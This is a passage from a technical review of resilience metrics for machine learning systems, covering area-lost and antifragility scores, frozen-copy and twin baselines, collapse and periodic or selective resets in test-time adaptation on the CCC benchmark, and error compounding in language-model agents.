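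Which loss looks worse can depend on the minimum acceptable performance. If the model starts at 90%, the one-day loss takes it down to 50% and the ten-day loss takes it down to 86%. If the minimum is 75%, only the one-day loss takes the model below it. If the minimum is 88%, both do, the first for one day and the second for ten. Reporting the depth and duration of each loss alongside the area avoids this problem.

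Averaging several curves can make short, deep losses look like one long, shallow loss. Suppose ten identical devices each lose 40 points for one day, one after another. Their average curve shows a 4-point loss lasting ten days, though no device had such a loss. Poulin and Kane warn that these "expected" curves may preserve the area but do not preserve the depths, durations and slopes. It's safer to calculate the measures for each device and then average them.

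Average accuracy and area lost also depend on how long the classifier is observed. Its accuracy averages 72% over the ten days under stress. If accuracy then stayed at 84% and measurement continued to day 100, the average would rise to 82.8% and the area lost would grow from 180 to 720 point-days, even though the classifier's response to the stress was the same.

Some researchers multiply several measures into a single score, which mixes resistance and recovery even more. RESMETRIC, a software tool from Koenig and colleagues, can multiply four factors: the lowest score, the recovery, a factor that shrinks as the average loss grows, and the slope of the recovery divided by the slope of the fall. Take two systems that both fall in a straight line from 90% to 50% and then return to 90%. One falls in a day and returns in four, while the other falls over eight days and returns in two. The slower-falling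 system loses twice the area, 200 point-days against 100, yet its combined score is 16 times as high. A factor of two comes from its faster recovery and a factor of eight from its slower fall. Koenig and colleagues note that the ratio of slopes can take any value while the other factors can't exceed 1, so the ratio implicitly gets more weight.

### Where a dip begins and ends

Several of the measures need a starting date, and a gradual decline has no obvious one. If an analyst missed the first day of stress in the example, the measured area lost would drop from 180 to 170 point-days, an error of 6%. The measured time to the lowest score would drop from three days to two, an error of a third.

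Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, measured this effect with classifiers that label each point on a curve as normal operation, loss or recovery. They trained the classifiers on simulated wireless networks in which some transmitters fail, then applied them to 270 simulated runs of an airport in bad weather. Aircraft queues build up slowly in a storm, so the classifiers detected the loss too late. For one of the best classifiers, the average error was under 2% for the area lost, but 8% for the duration of the loss stage and 11% for its average depth. Missing the start of a gradual fall changes the area little because little performance has been lost by then, but it changes the average depth much more because the missed points have the highest scores.

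On the wireless networks, the start of recovery was harder to detect than the start of the loss. The best classifier found only 68% of the recovery points and mistook most of the others for continuing loss. This is partly because Strzoda and colleagues marked recovery as starting when the simulated fault ended, and performance can look much the same just before and just after that moment. An owner who logs when a disturbance starts and stops, independently of the model's scores, doesn't have to guess these times from the curve.

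### The classifier that never learned and seemed to improve

Koenig and colleagues show how much can depend on finding the dips. They compared four systems on the gas data with worn sensors:

- a classifier trained once and never updated
- a classifier retrained on each preceding batch of measurements
- the adapting system from Gheibi and Weyns
- an ensemble, which combines many small models, inside the same adapting system

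The classifier that was never updated did worst. Its accuracy was below 80% the whole time, while the other three stayed above 80% until near the end.

Koenig and colleagues then calculated how "antifragile" each system was, meaning how much its response to disruption improved from one dip to the next. They measured each dip's lowest score, the reciprocal of its length, and the level regained. If a measure gets worse at every new dip, the system scores 0 on it. If it never gets worse, the system scores 1 plus its average rate of improvement. A mixture of rises and falls gives a score in between. The never-updated classifier got the highest average score of the four systems.

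It scored highest because the measure depends only on changes. Suppose a poor classifier sinks to 20%, 25% and 35% in three successive dips, while a good one sinks to 92%, 90% and 88%. For the lowest score, the poor classifier gets slightly more than 1 and the good one gets 0. A system close to perfect accuracy has almost no room to improve, so it's likely to score badly.

The number of dips also depends on the detection method, and RESMETRIC has three. One treats everything between two neighbouring peaks as a dip, another counts any stretch below a threshold, and the third fits straight lines to find steady stretches and treats what lies between them as dips. For accuracies of 90, 88, 89, 60, 89, 87 and 90%, the peak method finds three dips, with lowest scores of 88, 60 and 87%, two of which are small wobbles. A threshold of 80% finds one dip, which leaves no earlier dip to compare it with.

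With the peak method, Gheibi and Weyns's system came last in the antifragility ranking, despite being far more accurate than the never-updated classifier. With the line-fitting method, the software found only one dip for that system and couldn't calculate a score. The ensemble and the regularly retrained classifier both scored 0, while the never-updated classifier's score almost doubled. Results are more extreme when there are fewer dips. Two dips give only one change, so each measure yields either 0 or at least 1. Koenig and colleagues don't report antifragility for the threshold method, but at 80% the never-updated classifier would have had no score because it would have been in one unbroken dip.

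A frozen classifier can't learn, so its score is a useful control that shows how much apparent improvement occurs without adaptation. A fair comparison should also use the same dips for all four systems, with dates set from the sensors or the test schedule instead of from each system's own curve.

### Running an undisturbed twin

The example used a constant baseline, which is fair only if the task stays equally hard. Poulin and Kane describe two alternatives. The first is a baseline that follows ordinary variation but not the disruption, such as normal traffic for each hour of the day. The second is a target that changes with the disruption, such as the number of patients who need a hospital after an earthquake. Running the same model again without the disruption gives the first kind of baseline, with a separate value at every step.

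Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, used such a twin to test a program that relieves overloaded lines in a power grid. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. They ran it in a simulator on a small test grid, for 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days at five minutes a step. They altered only the readings that the agent received, so the grid itself was undamaged until the agent made a bad decision. There were three kinds of disturbance:

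- **Random errors** set one reading to zero or multiply it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The chance of a new error at each step ranged from 20% to 100%.
- **Gradient attacks** shift readings by up to 10% at every step, in whatever direction makes the agent's preferred action look worse.
- **A learned attacker** uses reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere. It can blank out readings, replace them with huge numbers or shift them by up to 10%.

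Under random errors and gradient attacks, the agent mostly kept more than 90% of its twin's total reward and lasted more than 90% as many steps before the grid failed. Under the learned attacker, both figures were below 30%. The table gives the average of each measure taken from the curves.

| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Reward area lost per 1,000 steps | Steps to lowest reward | Steps from lowest to highest reward |
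|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 20% | 6.1 | 47.4 | 479 | 527 |
| Random errors, 40% | 14.8 | 145.9 | 436 | 481 |
| Random errors, 60% | 19.3 | 55.1 | 453 | 411 |
| Random errors, 80% | 26.6 | 111.4 | 480 | 393 |
| Random errors, 100% | 33.7 | 78.0 | 431 | 405 |
| Gradient attacks | 1.7 | 9.8 | 476 | 467 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 109.3 | 424 | 518 |

Measured by area lost, the learned attacker looks less harmful than random errors at 40%, even though it shortened the runs by more than two thirds. A disturbed run's reward curve stops when the grid fails, so the area probably leaves out everything lost after a blackout. Anyone using this measure should either count the missing steps as lost reward or report survival alongside the area.

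The areas for random errors don't rise with the error rate either, so 35 runs were probably too few to measure them well. The area for the difference between the two grids' physical states did rise with each increase in the error rate, from 7.6 per 1,000 steps at 20% to 13.5 at 100%.

The two times hardly vary between disturbances, although the number of changed actions varies more than thirtyfold. Tjhay and colleagues measure restoration up to the highest reward after the low point, which may not be when the agent catches up with its twin. In a fluctuating curve, the lowest and highest points can fall almost anywhere, so these times are a poor measure of recovery. The disturbed agent sometimes earned more than its twin at the same step. Poulin and Kane mention a similar case, a seaport that exceeded its normal baseline after a disruption because it cleared delayed work during a quiet period.

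Some recoveries are still clear. In one run with the learned attacker, the disturbed grid drifted away from its twin and returned to the same state about 20 steps (100 minutes) later. After a smaller departure in the same run, it took about 200 steps to come close again. The agent recovered without learning, since its weights never changed. Unlike a frozen classifier, an agent acts on its surroundings, so a later action can undo an earlier mistake, though this takes extra steps.

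A twin run requires two copies of the same situation that differ only in the disturbance. A simulator can provide them if it repeats the same demand, weather and random events in both runs. For a classifier whose predictions don't affect its later inputs, it's enough to save the inputs and disturb one copy. But nobody can repeat a storm on a real power grid, and a sensor that has already worn out can't be compared with an unworn one unless somebody had installed a spare next to it.

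The twin also shares the agent's flaws. Under gradient attacks, the disturbed agent earned over 20% more reward per action than its twin. Its total reward was slightly lower at most, so it must have acted less often, which suggests that some of the twin's actions were unnecessary. An agent that matches its twin therefore resists bad readings but may still control the grid poorly.

### Predicting the curve from attacks and retraining

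Without a twin, one can try to predict the curve from the factors that raise and lower it. Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, did this for an image classifier that they attacked and then retrained repeatedly. Faddi (2023), in *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning*, names the two attacks as the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and Projected Gradient Descent, which does so in several smaller steps. The data included the number of misclassified images, memory use and the strength of the added noise.

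Of the resilience models that Faddi and colleagues tried, a linear regression with interactions followed and predicted the loss and recovery best. da Mata, Silva and Fiondella (2023), in *Predicting Resilience with Neural Networks*, write out this kind of model. The score in each period is the previous score plus a predicted change,

$$A(i) = A(i-1) + \Delta A(i),$$

and the change depends on covariates, which are measurements of the damaging and restoring influences. With noise strength $n$ and amount of retraining $r$, for example, it would be

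$$\Delta A(i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n(i) + \beta_2 r(i) + \beta_3\, n(i)\, r(i).$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ should be negative and $\beta_2$ positive. The interaction $\beta_3$ allows retraining to have a different effect when the attack is strong.

Under lasting stress, the equation can predict that accuracy keeps falling. Suppose $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = -20$, and an attack of strength 1 continues for weeks with no retraining. A classifier that started at 90% would have a predicted accuracy of 70% after one week, 50% after two and −10% after five. A real classifier's accuracy would more likely drop once and stay there. Using the change in noise as the covariate, instead of the noise level, would fix the repeated drops, and predicting the logit of the accuracy would keep predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%.

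The accuracy of a forecast also depends on which inputs are known in advance. Da Mata and colleagues tested their models on American employment from January 2020 to November 2022, with covariates such as industrial production and workplace closures. The models predict each month's change from that same month's covariates, so an actual forecast would have needed to predict the covariates first. A developer forecasting a deployed model's performance could use next month's planned retraining as a covariate, but would have to predict the strength of next month's attacks.

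Their best neural network had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.99, compared with 0.60 for the regression, and its error on the test months was 34 times lower. The comparison favors the network because it was tested on only the later half of the months used to test the regression, so the 34-fold difference reflects both the quality of the models and the difficulty of the months.

A curve predicted in this way is most useful as a baseline after the event. Suppose the regression, given last week's noise and retraining, predicts a rise from 60% to 75%, but the classifier reaches only 68%. The 7-point shortfall means the retraining worked less well than earlier rounds did, so there is good reason to inspect the new training data. Like the trend across many models, the prediction isn't a normative baseline, and it's a poor guide to an attack unlike any in the regression's data.

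Setting $r$ to zero gives a reasonable estimate of the score without retraining only if the amount of retraining varied independently of the attacks. If the developer always retrained just as an attack was fading, the regression couldn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the attack fading, however closely it fitted the curve.

### What raised the curve

Accuracy can rise after a dip because the developer retrained the model, the disturbance weakened, or the new cases are easier. These causes can produce the same curve, so telling them apart requires two control runs with a copy of the model frozen before the first update. The copy receives the same disturbed inputs as the updated model in one run, and the same cases without the disturbance in the other.

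In the example at the start, accuracy rose from 50% on day 3 to 84% on day 10. Suppose the developer began retraining after day 3 and had both controls.

| Accuracy (%) | Day 3 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model, disturbed inputs ($U$) | 50 | 84 |
| Frozen copy, disturbed inputs ($F$) | 50 | 70 |
| Frozen copy, undisturbed inputs ($C$) | 90 | 95 |

If $\Delta$ is the change from day 3 to day 10, the rise splits into three parts:

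$$\Delta U = \underbrace{\Delta C}_{\text{easier cases}} + \underbrace{\Delta (F - C)}_{\text{weaker disturbance}} + \underbrace{\Delta (U - F)}_{\text{retraining}}.$$

Easier cases account for 5 points of the recovery, since the frozen copy also improved on undisturbed inputs. The disturbance lowered the frozen copy's performance by 40 points on day 3 and 25 on day 10, so the disturbance's weakening accounts for another 15. The model regained 85% of its loss, but retraining accounts for only the remaining 14 points, less than half of the recovery.

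The developer could also run the updated model on undisturbed inputs to check whether retraining made it worse there. If it scored 91% on those inputs on day 10 and the frozen copy scored 95%, retraining would have raised the score under stress by 14 points and lowered the score in ordinary conditions by 4.

In attacks such as those on Faddi's classifier, the attacker calculates the noise from the model under attack. Noise calculated from the updated model may do little to the frozen copy, making that copy look better than it is. Each model should therefore face equally strong attacks calculated from that model. A further control is to retrain another copy for just as long on ordinary images. If it recovers equally well, the benefit came from more training rather than from training on attacked images.

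An agent's actions change its next inputs, so a frozen copy can't share the updated agent's inputs and needs its own copy of the simulated environment, as in the power-grid study. For a system that adapts continually or that engineers reset from time to time, the copy saved at release shows the combined effect of all the updates, and a copy saved just before an update shows the effect of that update alone.

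With natural drift, there are often no undisturbed inputs for the frozen copy. If there are enough labelled examples, a reference model retrained for each period can show roughly how hard the new data are. When nothing else is possible, it is still worth running the frozen copy on the same inputs as the updated model. This needs no labels beyond those already used to score the updated model, and it separates the effect of retraining from changes that would have happened anyway.

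## Long trials of models that adapt while running

Retraining a model usually requires fresh labels, which deployed systems often lack. In test-time adaptation, a model instead updates itself during use from the unlabelled inputs it receives. These updates can raise or lower its performance over time, and a short test may end before any harm appears.

### One update step

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a method that makes a classifier's predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

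$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. For each batch of images, Tent works as follows:

1. The network's normalisation layers rescale the signals passing through them, using the mean and spread of the current batch in place of those from training.
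2. The network classifies the batch.
3. Tent computes the entropy of the predictions and adjusts the scale and shift settings of the normalisation layers to lower it. These settings are under 1% of the model's parameters.
4. The adjusted network classifies the next batch.

Suppose a model gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for wolf and 0.1 for fox, so that $H$ is 0.90. If the model's raw scores for the classes could move freely, a small step that lowers entropy would change the score for class $k$ in proportion to

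$$p_k(\ln p_k + H).$$

This is positive only if $p_k$ is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.41 here, so the score for dog rises and the other two fall. The formula doesn't use the true label, so if the animal is a wolf, the update increases the model's confidence in the wrong label.

The method helps as long as confident predictions are mostly right. On ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the first step alone. But when Wang and colleagues took a classifier trained on handwritten digits and ran it on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

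Errors can also reinforce themselves. All images share the same scale and shift settings, so an update that favours "dog" on one image tends to favour it on others. The model then mislabels more images as dogs in the next batch, and the following update strengthens the bias. A model that labelled every image "dog" with complete certainty would have zero entropy, the best possible score on Tent's objective, but its accuracy would be 0.1% on 1,000 equally common classes.

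Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, reproduced the problem with only two inputs and two classes. They rotated the data slightly, added noise and minimised entropy. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With much stronger noise, accuracy rose at first, but the updates then moved the model past the good settings to ones where it used the noise to make confident, wrong predictions.

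### The frozen model as the baseline

The natural baseline for an adapting model, as for a retrained one, is a frozen copy run on the same stream of inputs. The frozen copy is also an option for the owner, who could switch the updates off. Using the release score as the baseline would again penalize the model for harder inputs. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% on clean photographs to 18% on severely corrupted ones even when the model does not adapt.

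Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below the frozen model's. Other researchers use the word for a model that predicts only a few classes. The first definition is easier to test, and it also covers models that fail in other ways.

Whether an adapting model appears better than a frozen one depends on the length of the trial. Suppose the adapting model scores 40% on the first million images and 5% on everything after that, while the frozen model scores 17% throughout. The adapting model's average stays above 17% until about 2.9 million images, by which point it has been worse than the frozen model for two thirds of the trial. An average over the whole stream therefore shows a collapse late, and a trial of one million images doesn't show it at all.

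### A stream of constant difficulty

Before 2023, researchers usually tested continual adaptation by joining the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at their highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues found the stream too short. The corruptions also differ in difficulty, so a score could fall either because the model was failing or because the corruption was harder.

Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to each image and gradually fades one out while the other fades in. Severity changes in steps of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5. They applied every combination of two corruptions and two severities to 5,000 photographs and measured the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50, which took 463 million classifications. To control the difficulty, they then chose paths through the combinations that kept this accuracy close to a target of about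 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Because the frozen model's accuracy stays nearly constant on such a path, a lasting fall in an adapting model's accuracy suggests that its own updates caused it.

Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. The stream stays at each step of the path for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. Combining these three speeds with three orderings of the corruptions and three levels of difficulty gives 27 runs.

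The table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-50 with each method.

| Accuracy (%) | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SLR | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
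| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

"Batch statistics only" applies Tent's first step but does no learning, so it accumulates no errors. ETA minimises entropy like Tent but skips images that the model is unsure about or that resemble earlier ones. EATA is ETA plus a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. CoTTA trains the model on the predictions of a slowly changing copy and resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their starting values at every step. SLR discourages the model from predicting some classes more often than others.

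Six of the seven earlier methods that learn did worse than the frozen model on CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. Two of the six had done well on the shorter stream, where CoTTA scored almost twice as high as the frozen model and ETA more than twice as high. CoTTA and SLR failed even though they include safeguards against collapse.

EATA was the exception, but only with some networks. On a vision transformer, it scored 44.4% on the shorter stream, ahead of the frozen model's 40.1%, but on CCC-Medium it scored 38.5%, behind the frozen model's 42.0%. Doubling the penalty on weight changes lowered its score to 16.5%.

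The row for batch statistics is a useful second baseline. On CCC-Easy, ETA was 7 points more accurate than the frozen model but slightly less accurate than this simpler method, so its learning gave no net benefit over the whole stream.

### Resetting every thousand updates

Press and colleagues proposed RDumb, a simple method that runs ETA but restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates. With ResNet-50, RDumb had the highest average on all four streams, although its lead over EATA on CCC-Hard is within the variation between runs. Press and colleagues also compared RDumb with EATA on CCC-Medium using nine networks. RDumb scored higher on seven and at most 0.4 points lower on the other two.

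Periodic resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On a new corruption, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so a reset loses little accuracy. On a separate set of corruptions, the interval between resets made little difference as long as it wasn't too short. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% every 1,000 and 46.4% every 2,000.

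Resets limit how long errors can accumulate, but they don't guarantee a better score than the frozen model's. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% frozen and 8.0% with RDumb.

### When and where to reset

RDumb resets the model on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model is doing. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and about 40% lowered it, by 11.6 points. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the short term, so resetting helps overall only if it prevents a larger loss from later collapse. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier peak.

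Their alternative resets only some layers, and only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, the rule has four steps:

1. Average the model's raw class scores over the batch and convert the result to probabilities $\hat{p}_c$.
2. Compute the concentration $C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c$. With 1,000 classes, this runs from −6.9 for a perfectly even spread to 0 for a single class.
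3. Compare $C_t$ with $\bar{C}_{t-1}$, a running average that starts at a high value. If $C_t$ is no higher, update the average and carry on.
4. If $C_t$ is higher, restore the original weights in a share $r_t$ of the layers, counting back from the output, and return the running average to its starting value.

The share grows with the size of the excess:

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1}),$$

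up to a maximum of 1. For ResNet-50, $r_0$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_r$ is 20, so an excess of 0.01 resets 70% of the layers and an excess of 0.025 resets them all. Layers near the output go first because earlier studies found that wrong labels corrupt them first. A further term in the training objective pulls important weights back towards their averages from before the resets.

The running average can only fall between resets, so ordinary fluctuation will eventually trigger a reset even in a model that hasn't collapsed. Lim and colleagues tested whether these unnecessary resets matter by making them more frequent, and accuracy improved. The rule is therefore better understood as a precaution than as a way to detect collapse.

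They used four benchmarks. The first two were CCC and the joined ImageNet-C stream. The third repeats 20 times a set of four corruptions, chosen because the frozen model scores below 10% on each. The fourth has 109 classes and repeats four styles of image (clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches) 20 times. The table shows results for ResNet-50. They added both kinds of reset to ROID, which continually mixes the original weights into the adapted ones. PeTTA varies its penalty with the model's distance from its starting weights.

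| Accuracy (%) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Joined ImageNet-C | Repeated corruptions, 1st and 20th pass | Repeated styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 3.1, 3.1 | 32.5 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 35.5 | 18.8, 37.2 | 43.9 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 | 47.8 | 31.3, 36.4 | 41.6 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 | 31.6 | 11.9, 12.4 | 42.8 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 48.6 | 35.3, 38.0 | 46.2 |
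| ROID, periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 48.0 | 35.6, 35.8 | 46.0 |
| ROID, selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 49.5 | 35.7, 43.0 | 46.5 |

Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement on CCC-Hard, which is a relative gain. The absolute gain is 6.8 points, from 15.4% to 22.2%. They tuned the rule on a small part of CCC-Hard, the benchmark where it gains most, so the smaller gains on the other benchmarks are better evidence that it generalises.

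A full reset discards what the model has learned, and this loss is clearest when the same corruptions repeat. ROID was no better on the twentieth pass than on the first with periodic resets, but it gained 7 points with selective resets because it kept some of what it had learned.

Most of the benefit comes from the selective resets. On one ordering and speed of CCC, ROID alone averaged 33.9% over the three levels. It averaged 34.5% with periodic resets, 37.3% with only selective resets and 38.3% with the full method. The full method took 0.200 seconds a batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID alone.

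When each was added to EATA, selective resets scored slightly lower than ReservoirTTA on CCC-Easy (50.4% against 51.5%) but higher on CCC-Hard (16.2% against 7.6%). EATA alone scored 8.7% on CCC-Hard in the first study and 0.8% in the second, possibly because Press and colleagues had changed how EATA estimates the importance of each weight.

### Twenty repeats, then a hundred

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found the same dependence on length in methods that use a teacher, a second copy of the model whose predictions guide the first. The teacher's weights are usually a moving average,

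$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n.$$

After $n$ updates, the original weights make up $\beta^n$ of this average, and the rest comes from students that may have learned from wrong predictions. A larger $\beta$ only slows the loss of the original weights. Even when $\beta$ is 0.9999, their share falls to 37% after 10,000 updates and to less than 0.01% after 100,000.

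In one test, a model trained to agree with such a teacher scored 27.3% on a standard ImageNet-C sequence, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. Over 20 repeats of the sequence, it averaged only 7.9%, while with a teacher that never changed it averaged 31.3%. Even 20 repeats can be too few to identify the better method. CoTTA with the slower moving average beat CoTTA with a fixed teacher over 20 repeats but fell far below it when the trial continued to 100.

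An increase in negative flips, images that the frozen model classifies correctly and the adapted model does not, can be a warning before accuracy falls. Sójka and colleagues found that CoTTA's negative flips kept increasing over the repeats, including on ImageNet-C, where its average accuracy was still the highest of any method.

In these longer trials, RDumb, which periodically resets the model, had the highest average over five streams with batches of 64, at 53.3% compared with 36.4% for the frozen model. With batches of 10 it averaged 46.2%, behind a fixed-teacher method at 48.8%, and on a stream of clip art, paintings and similar images it did worse than the frozen model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists small batches and streams of closely related neighbouring inputs among the conditions that raise the risk of collapse.

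Some long trials end without collapse. Press and colleagues saw no collapse when they ran Tent on 100 million small, corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports none for three methods over 256 batches of similar images. But Sójka and colleagues measured 20.1% accuracy for Tent on 20 repeats of a CIFAR-10 sequence, compared with 56.5% for the frozen model. The networks and settings differed, so a result for one network or setting is weak evidence about another.

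Results on partial resets also conflict. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) triggered resets when the predictions changed suddenly. It averaged 44.2% on CCC-Medium with full resets and 41.7% with partial ones, compared with 41.6% for resets on RDumb's timetable. Mishra's partial resets moved every weight part of the way back, whereas Lim and colleagues restored some layers completely and left the rest alone, which may explain why only theirs helped. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) keeps the model frozen and uses information from earlier inputs to correct its predictions, so it needs no resets.

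### What a reset shows about recovery

Resetting a model to its release weights restores its release score only if the stress has ended. Suppose fog lowers a camera system's accuracy from 90% to 50%, adaptation raises it to 65%, and the fog then clears. If the adapted weights score 80% in clear weather, a reset immediately brings the score back to 90%. But the reset also discards what the system learned in the fog, so it will have to start adapting from scratch when the fog returns.

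Resetting a model while the stress lasts undoes the harm from earlier updates, along with any benefit. Recovery by adaptation is how far performance then rises above what the original weights would score on the same inputs. The measures from the performance curve apply to each stretch between resets, but a jump in performance at a reset should count separately, as a repair that needed only a saved copy of the model.

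Three curves from the same stream would keep these effects apart: the frozen model ($F$), the adapting model without resets ($U$) and the adapting model with resets ($R$). At any point,

$$R - F = (U - F) + (R - U).$$

The first term on the right is what adaptation does by itself, and the second is what the resets add. For ETA on CCC-Medium, the averages give

$$21.6 = -16.2 + 37.8.$$

On CCC-Medium, adaptation lowered accuracy by 16.2 points without resets and raised it by 21.6 points with them. On the joined ImageNet-C stream, resets added only 2.7 points because ETA had not yet collapsed. A fourth curve, for batch statistics alone, would show that 10.6 of the 21.6 points gained on CCC-Medium required no learning.

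The curves should show accuracy over short, equal intervals, mark the resets, and continue well past the longest period the owner plans to run the model without maintenance. Inputs in everyday use are unlabelled, but the owner can run the frozen copy alongside the adapting model and label a small sample from time to time. With 400 labelled inputs, the margin of error on each accuracy is at most about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an adapting model at 39% from a frozen copy at 17%, or to detect that the adapting model has fallen to 1%.

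## Agents that make and repair errors during a task

An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. Its weights normally stay fixed during the task, but stress can still accumulate because each step adds to the context, the text that the model receives as input for the next step. As the context grows, it comes to include the agent's own mistakes. If an agent that books travel notes the wrong date in step 3, all its later searches will use that date, even if it runs them well.

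### A constant chance of error

The simplest baseline, which the earlier twenty-step example also used, assumes that an agent gets each of $n$ independent steps right with probability $p$ and repairs no errors. Its expected success rate is then $p^n$. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the expected success rate over 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%.

Now suppose that the agent immediately repairs half its errors. Only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error, so expected success rises to $0.995^{100}$, or 60.6%. A second agent that makes errors on 0.5% of steps and never repairs any also reaches 60.6%. The first agent is better at recovery and the second at resistance, but their success rates are identical. In general, if $e$ is the error rate and $r$ the share of errors repaired, expected success is

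$$S(n) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

This depends only on the product $e(1-r)$, so testing the agents on longer or shorter tasks wouldn't distinguish them either. A log of their steps would, because the first agent averages one error per 100 steps and the second makes half as many. The difference matters if conditions change. If a tool stopped returning the error messages that prompt the first agent's repairs, that agent's success rate would fall to 36.6%, while the second agent's would stay at 60.6%.

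*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same baseline to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$, which is about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps, where $p$ is the accuracy per step. When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, success falls below one half at 693 steps instead of 69, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

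*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the formula "only a baseline" and adds a state between success and failure. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability $q$, while a run that contains an error returns to clean with probability $r$ or fails permanently with probability $b$. With $q$ and $b$ fixed at the paper's illustrative values of 0.03 and 0.05, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.1 increases an agent's chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps from 11% to 44%, and raising it to 0.5 increases the chance to 77%.

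### When earlier errors mislead the model

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have been 86% after 15 turns.

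In one study, a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Earlier errors therefore weren't counted again, but the accuracy of single turns still fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

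The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is stronger evidence than a correlation in ordinary logs, because they chose the errors themselves and so task difficulty can't explain their result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports such a correlation from repeated runs of a set of tool-use tasks. An unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would also be unusual. That figure controls for the model and the task, but unusual calls could still cluster because one part of a task is hard.

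Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't show self-conditioning. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped the models that don't reason first, although an agent that needs its earlier results can't discard them. The test doesn't measure recovery, because Sinha and colleagues give no credit for correcting a mistake when they score success on the whole task.

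### Half-lives on real tasks

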